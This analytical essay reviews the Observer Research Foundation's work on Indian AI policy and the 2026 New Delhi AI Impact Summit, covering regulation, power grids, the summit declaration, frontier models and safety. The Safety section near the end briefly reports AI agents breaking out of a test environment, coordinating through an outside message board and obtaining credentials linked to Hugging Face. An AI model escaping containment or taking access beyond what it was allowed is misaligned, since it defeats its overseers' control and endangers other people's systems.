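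The list is sensible, if not very surprising. The following month, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a sharper diagnosis, which argued that India had concentrated on computing and language models and neglected talent, data and research. Ranking the shortages is harder than listing them, and more useful to a minister with a limited budget. There is also disagreement over whether India should build its own large models at all. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, considered whether doing so was strategically necessary or premature, and noted that models like DeepSeek could displace the low-cost services on which India's IT industry depends.

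ORF's authors disagree about regulation. Vivek Mishra and Pankaj Fanase think that American and European laws can serve as templates for India, while Malhotra prefers lighter rules for each sector. Mishra and Fanase also welcome the Council of Europe's treaty as a landmark, seven months after Saran and his co-authors found it inadequate. The disagreement is a point in ORF's favour, because it suggests that nobody tells its researchers what position to take, at least on this subject.

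The editing is less impressive. Mishra and Fanase write that 57 other countries adopted the treaty with the United States, Britain and the EU, but 57 is the number that negotiated it, and only about ten parties signed on the first day. In their note, the editors describe AI helping India become a $26 trillion economy by 2027, but the article they cite is about 2047, India's hundredth year of independence.

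Antara Ghosal Singh's chapter is probably the most original. She uses Chinese-language sources to describe how scholars, industry and the public in China see the country's AI industry and India's, which few readers in Delhi or Washington could have found out for themselves.

### Electricity

In *Grids Will Decide the Global South's AI Future*, written for ORF America, Prasanna (2026) argues that the main obstacle to AI in the Global South is the power grid, a more basic problem than data or talent. Excluding China, the Global South has about half of the world's internet users but only about a tenth of its data centre capacity, so much of its data is processed abroad. Data centres need steady power, and many developing countries have unreliable grids. She concludes that without better grids, these countries will remain mostly consumers of AI.

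She recommends batteries, data centres close to renewable plants, and grids that can cope with variable solar and wind power. She also wants faster permits, and points to Vietnam, where technology firms can buy renewable electricity directly from producers.

One objection is that people can benefit from AI without a data centre nearby. A clinic in Kenya, for example, can use a model that runs in Ireland. Prasanna could answer that models built elsewhere may not suit local needs, a risk she raises. But running a model in a local data centre does not make it suit local needs. She cites Google's investment in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, as a success, and Google will presumably decide what runs there. Saran sees dependence on such companies' infrastructure as the central problem.

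India's figures support Prasanna's point about batteries and flexible grids better than her claim that electricity matters more than everything else. Ghanshyam Prasad, head of India's Central Electricity Authority, told a panel in February 2026 that data centres were already projected to need about 16 gigawatts, according to Digital Watch's *Indias Roadmap to an AGI-Enabled Future* (2026). India had over 250 gigawatts of renewable capacity and had added 40 in ten months. But solar and wind plants produce on average only about a quarter of their rated capacity, so 16 gigawatts of constant demand would take roughly a quarter of what such a fleet generates. Data centres also run all night, when solar plants produce nothing.

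### Concentrated power and loss of control

Saran and his co-authors give much less space to the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. One of the twelve paragraphs in the 2023 essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can teach itself any mental task humans can do. They report that "many believe" it will threaten humanity's existence, but do not say whether they agree. None of the agreements they propose would limit the training of such a system or require anyone to test it.

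One of the eight chapters in *GeoTechnoGraphy* is about AI, and two are about the big technology companies. According to Doszpodné Polgár's summary, Saran and Sarma use the AI chapter to discuss jobs, driverless cars and liability, and they judge that AI systems are unlikely to become conscious. But consciousness has little to do with control, because a system that feels nothing could still pursue a goal its makers never intended and resist correction.

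The governance chapter in the 2025 volume ends with four recommendations, none specifically about the most advanced models. Nandi notes that the EU presumes a model poses a "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 calculations, but she focuses on computing as a strategic asset.

Other Indian researchers have put more weight on the danger. *India's AI Gambit*, from the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, singles out models that could copy themselves, go out of control or help people make biological or chemical weapons. It suggests a mandatory national security assessment for every model that India develops or imports.

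ORF has a reasonable case for its priorities. India does not train the world's most capable models and has little say in how American and Chinese laboratories build them, but it can decide who owns its data centres and what its regulators demand. Still, a country that relies on imported models has all the more reason to check them before it builds public services on them.

The two concerns can conflict. If companies release powerful models for anyone to download, they spread power more widely, but nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Saran and Sarma come close to this problem when, according to CEBRI, they ask whether a few should control the code of new technologies or everyone should have access to it. A policy that aims only to break up concentrated power would always favour open access, even for the models that the Strategic Foresight Group wants India to screen.

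## ORF's campaign around the 2026 AI Impact Summit

Between August 2025 and January 2026, ORF and its partners held 22 events to prepare for the AI Impact Summit. Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026) summarised the discussions for ORF in *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* and drew seven recommendations from them. They wrote that the events would "contribute towards the Leaders' Declaration", the statement that governments planned to adopt at the summit. ORF seldom makes such a specific claim about its influence, and anyone can check it because both texts are public.

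### The events

Eight of the events took place in India. The other 14 were in New York, Cairo, Barcelona, Johannesburg, Cape Town, Doha, Menlo Park in California, Geneva, Paris, Dubai and Abu Dhabi. India's foreign ministry or one of its diplomatic missions was a partner in four of the 22. Reliance Foundation was a partner in two, both in New York on 24 September during the UN General Assembly. Carnegie India was a partner in two, in Menlo Park and Geneva.

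The total slightly overstates ORF's activity because it counts sessions. Two panels at the same Spain-India forum in Barcelona count as two events, for example. One New York event was about aid, trade and India's place in a multipolar world, and its listed topics do not include AI. AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* puts the number of pre-summit events at more than 500, so ORF ran fewer than one in twenty. Its reach abroad was more impressive, since few Indian institutions could have held meetings in eleven foreign cities in about four months.

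ORF held ten more events between 17 and 20 February, according to its *India AI Impact Summit Week* (2026). They covered AI in schools, smart cities, digital public infrastructure (DPI), markets for data and the spread of AI to whole populations. ORF also held a meeting with a delegation from GIZ, the German development agency, and a "high-level" technology roundtable.

### What ORF recommended

The seven recommendations run roughly as follows:

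1. Governments should regulate AI flexibly and according to its use. They should let companies try out products in regulatory sandboxes, where a regulator supervises a limited trial.
2. Developing countries should pass data protection laws that make clear when companies need consent to train models on personal data.
3. Governments, companies and universities should train more people, including doctors, farming experts and others who know a field well but are not AI engineers.
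4. India should use its huge population to test uses of AI, and export the ones that work to other developing countries.
5. Other countries should adopt open DPI on the Indian model, so that smaller AI firms can compete with large ones.
6. Governments should plan for AI's electricity and water needs together with its data centres.
7. Middle powers such as India, Australia, Japan, Brazil and South Africa should form coalitions with other developing countries to set standards and build AI together.

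The advice on data conflicts with the advice on testing. Yadav and colleagues repeat Saran's complaint that developing countries supply data and gain little from it, then suggest that India become a "living AI laboratory". But a foreign company that tests a product on millions of Indian farmers learns a great deal from how they use it, and Yadav and colleagues want developing countries to keep that knowledge. Consent rules would help, although a farmer who needs the service has little reason to refuse.

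The advice on energy and water addresses a gap in regulation. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection, that a company can build a data centre in India without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment. They estimate that a data centre uses 25.5 million litres of water a year for each megawatt of capacity. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would need about 25 billion litres a year. The government has guidelines on energy use, but no penalties for ignoring them. Yadav and colleagues ask for planning standards but do not say whether these should be binding, a question companies would contest.

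### Two funds and a transparency forum

The most concrete ideas came from two of the meetings in Africa. In Cairo, participants proposed a Global AI Infrastructure Fund and a Multilingual AI Fund. They wanted to help developing countries build their own AI and to stop rich countries and established companies from monopolising computing power and the large models that other products depend on. The report doesn't give the size of either fund or name any donors.

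An infrastructure fund would have to be very large to make much difference. Governments and others at the Paris summit put $400 million into an initiative for public-interest AI, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. Singh and colleagues put the cost of building data centres in India at about $7 per watt, among the lowest in the world. At that price, $400 million would build about 57 megawatts of capacity, probably not including the chips. India already had about 1,500 megawatts in 2025.

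The language fund looks more realistic, because recording and transcribing speech in smaller languages costs far less than building data centres. The closest result from the summit was a voluntary pledge by thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian start-up Sarvam AI, to test their models better in under-represented languages. That should expose some bad translations, but the pledge provides no money to collect the missing data.

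In Johannesburg, participants proposed an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board. The G20 set up that board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its members share information about risks, agree on standards and review how well each applies them, but the board cannot force anyone to comply. In an AI version, governments would presumably agree on what developers should disclose and then check on one another.

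The Financial Stability Board is useful because its members include the countries that supervise the world's biggest banks. An AI forum would need the United States for the same reason. But at the summit, the American delegation's head, Michael Kratsios, explicitly rejected global governance of AI, as Mishra (2026) recounts in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*. Yadav and colleagues did not include the forum or either fund in their own seven recommendations.

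### Comparing the recommendations with the declaration

The New Delhi Declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The AI Impact Summit's published text (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which is non-binding.

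| ORF's recommendation | Nearest passage in the declaration | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible regulation | Voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that "enable innovation" | Close |
| Data protection and consent | None | None |
| Training and skills | Reskilling, vocational training, AI literacy and a workforce playbook | Close |
| India as a testing ground and exporter | Wide diffusion of AI uses through a Global AI Impact Commons, with no special role for India | Partial |
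| DPI on the Indian model | "Robust digital infrastructure" and open-source applications | Weak |
| Energy and water planning | Energy-efficient AI and a playbook on resilient infrastructure, with nothing specific on water or grids | Partial |
| Coalitions of middle powers | International cooperation in general | Weak |

The largest gap is on data. Yadav and colleagues treat the extraction of data from developing countries as a central injustice, but the word "data" does not appear in the declaration. Nor does the phrase "digital public infrastructure" (DPI). Research ICT Africa reports that the signatories committed to frameworks for sovereign AI and cross-border DPI, but the text contains no such commitment. The weak result on coalitions is easier to understand, because ORF wanted middle powers to band together against limits that the United States and China might impose, and neither government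 was likely to endorse that.

The close matches are on subjects that almost any government would support, and there are good reasons, including timing, not to credit them to ORF. On 10 February officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), to EU member states. The final version differs from this draft only in spelling, minor grammar and the list of endorsers. Yadav and colleagues published their report about six days later, too late to affect the wording. The events could still have had an effect, since the last took place on 29 January and diplomats had attended some of them.

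A second reason is that the two texts have a common source. The Indian government organised the summit around seven themes, including skills, inclusion, trust and resource efficiency. The declaration has a section for each theme, and ORF chose event topics that fitted the government's priorities. The two texts would therefore overlap even if no official had read ORF's work.

Ideas distinctive to ORF's events are a better test of its influence. They include the two funds, the transparency forum and the rules on consent for training data, and none of these three got into the declaration. Carnegie India has a better claim to have contributed. It was a "knowledge partner" to the working group that produced the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have worked, and the signatories took note of the Commons by name. ORF's report describes no comparable role.

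### Does India need frontier models?

Yadav and colleagues advise India to become the world's "use-case capital" instead of competing in "a frontier model race it need not win". Two of ORF's vice presidents have made similar arguments.

In *The AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay for the Indian newspaper *The Telegraph*, Pant (2026) praised "small AI", meaning cheap systems that work in many languages and with poor internet connections. He thought India could offer a "third way" between American entrepreneurship and China's state-led model. He acknowledged obstacles, including India's modest computing capacity, its dependence on foreign chips and its unfinished work on data protection. He wrongly listed manufacturing, agriculture and healthcare among the summit's seven official themes.

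In December 2026, Rudra Chaudhuri told the news agency ANI that the United States and China were trying to build the best engine, but that an engine is no use without roads. He also predicted that "models will be commoditised, whether it's Chinese, French, or American", according to webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026).

A product becomes a commodity when buyers stop caring who made it and choose on price. If that happens to AI models, the companies that train them will earn thin profits, and most of the benefit will go to whoever uses them well. India has over a billion people, many languages and a lot of software engineers, so it could then do well without spending tens of billions of dollars on training.

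The best evidence for this view is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by only some months. A system that advises farmers on pests does not need the most capable model, and an older one may work well. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also reports that analysts consider wider adoption a more immediate concern for India than the dangers of frontier AI. But the lag may grow. Participants at ORF's Menlo Park event in December 2025 discussed a "widening performance gap" between open and proprietary models.

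A more serious problem is that governments can restrict the sale of commodities. In 2022 India itself banned exports of wheat, one of the most commoditised products. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for everyone who was not an American national. Anthropic described the order as an export control measure based on national security powers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Customers regained access on 1 July.

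An Indian business could have switched to another American company for those weeks, but the same government has authority over all of those companies. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the American framework for new frontier models is voluntary in name only. In India, Reddy considered what the American rules would mean for access to such models abroad in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Yadav and colleagues had warned that the United States and China could limit innovation in other countries, and proposed a coalition of middle powers in response. Research ICT Africa notes that the summit produced no new coalition of this kind.

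Several Indians want their country to have more control over the technology itself:

- In October 2026 Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of Sarvam AI, warned that India could become a "digital colony", according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026). His company builds Indian models and would gain if the government took his advice.
- The columnist Nitin Desai has no such product to sell. In Business Standard's *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (2026), he called for policies that would stop India from depending on others and let it keep some control over AI.
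- Pankaj Saran (2026), in *India's AI Moment*, argued that being the use-case capital was welcome but not enough. He heads NatStrat, an Indian security think tank, and should not be confused with ORF's president. In his view the United States and China increasingly want AI for scientific discovery and national security, and India should draw on its record in space, atomic energy and vaccines to do the same.

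The June order shows that India needs a fallback, but not that it must train a frontier model. A downloaded open-weight model is a fairly good fallback because no government can switch it off. India would need enough computing power at home to run such models at scale, and the government's target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 would help. But those chips come from abroad, and researchers at ISAS (2026) warn that India's talk of sovereignty will conflict with its reliance on foreign chips and cloud services. Konark Bhandari, in the Carnegie India collection, suggests that India become hard to replace in part of the chip supply chain, such as packaging and testing, to gain bargaining power.

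ORF's argument is therefore strong for farming, schools and most public services, but much weaker for cyber defence and military research, where using a model some months behind an opponent's could be a real handicap.

### Whose Global South?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, objected before the summit that the term "Global South" makes very diverse countries sound like one. Rwanda and Nigeria are competing with India to be the place where companies test and expand their products. The United Arab Emirates has capital to invest, which most of the others lack. India also sells software platforms to other developing countries.

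This criticism applies to ORF. Yadav and colleagues recommend that other countries adopt India's DPI and that India export AI products to them, and they present this as solidarity. It may benefit everyone, but Kenya or Egypt could come to depend on Indian systems much as India now depends on American ones. The report does not discuss that possibility, though it does record what people said in Cairo, Johannesburg and Cape Town, where local participants could speak for their own countries.

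The term also hides differences within countries. AI Now points out that automated welfare decisions in India have denied people benefits with little accountability. Mishra adds that some people without an Aadhaar number have been unable to get food subsidies. A poor family that loses its rations because of a faulty system is little better off if the system is Indian. ORF's authors recommend consent and data-sharing rules for DPI, but no remedy for people wrongly excluded, such as a right to appeal to a human official.

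AI Now also doubts that leading in AI applications will give India much power. It compares start-ups that build on other companies' models and cloud services to "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". Chaudhuri's forecast partly answers this objection, because a start-up that can easily change models is not tied to any one company. But the start-up would still have to rent its computing from the large companies, as Saran and his co-authors pointed out in 2024.

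Mishra thinks the government wasted an opportunity. At the summit India signed an AI agreement with Brazil, which wants clear legal duties for large technology companies. It also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to reduce China's hold on critical minerals, and sought investment from the American companies it had criticised. He accepts that India has reasons to work with everyone. Still, it is hard to lead an alternative to the American model while relying so heavily on American companies, and ORF's "third way" has the same difficulty.

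### Safety

Safety has slipped down the agenda from one summit to the next. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the main statement from Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's, where the corresponding section is called "Secure and Trusted AI". The change in wording matters because security is mostly about protecting systems from attackers and misuse, whereas safety also covers systems that behave in ways their makers never intended.

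The count does exaggerate the decline a little. One of the summit's working groups covered "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed a shared library of testing tools. The signatories recognised the Trusted AI Commons, which appears to be the same project. Researchers also launched a network for trustworthy AI in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. Some of the summit's critics never wanted a return to Bletchley's agenda. AI Now and Research ICT Africa both think earlier discussions neglected present harms, such as discrimination and online hate, in favour of future ones.

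In ORF's text, Yadav and colleagues are ambivalent about safety. They promise in the introduction that safety and governance will remain important, but in their recommendation on regulation they mention safety mainly to note that it has no universal standard, and they warn against rules that would hold up innovation. They do not recommend testing frontier models before release or before Indian ministries start to rely on them. Pant wrote more bluntly that India wanted to move the conversation on from "abstract anxieties" about safety and competitive advantage.

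Some participants at ORF's events took the dangers more seriously. In January 2026 a meeting in Geneva discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and how failures could spread among connected or abandoned agents. These concerns seemed much less abstract later that year, after AI agents broke out of a test environment, worked together through an outside message board and obtained login credentials linked to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes how this and similar incidents revived the Indian debate over binding rules.

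Two specialists quoted by Business Standard disagreed about where such rules should apply. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing company AiEnsured, wanted an independent regulator that could demand tests of frontier models and delay their release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, thought rules on models should stay voluntary for now because India mostly uses other countries' models. He wanted binding rules on how companies use AI in areas like hiring, credit and insurance. His position is closer to ORF's preference for regulating uses, but he wanted the rules to be compulsory and India to be able to test systems independently.

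A safety institute would be the obvious place for that testing, but ORF's seven recommendations do not mention one. Chaudhuri reported in a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that supporters of an Indian institute thought it could help international cooperation and encourage other developing countries to set up their own. A year later, Nandi (2025) still described the institute as a proposal in *AI Governance in India*. That November, about 100 people attended a pre-summit event on safety institutes for the Global South, according to LIRNEasia (2025), a Sri Lankan think tank that took part.

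By September 2026 the government had established an IndiaAI Safety Institute to work on testing and standards, according to Business Standard. Eight days after that article, the *Hindustan Times* published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute has probably not yet done much that outsiders can see if someone who follows the subject could still call for one to be created.
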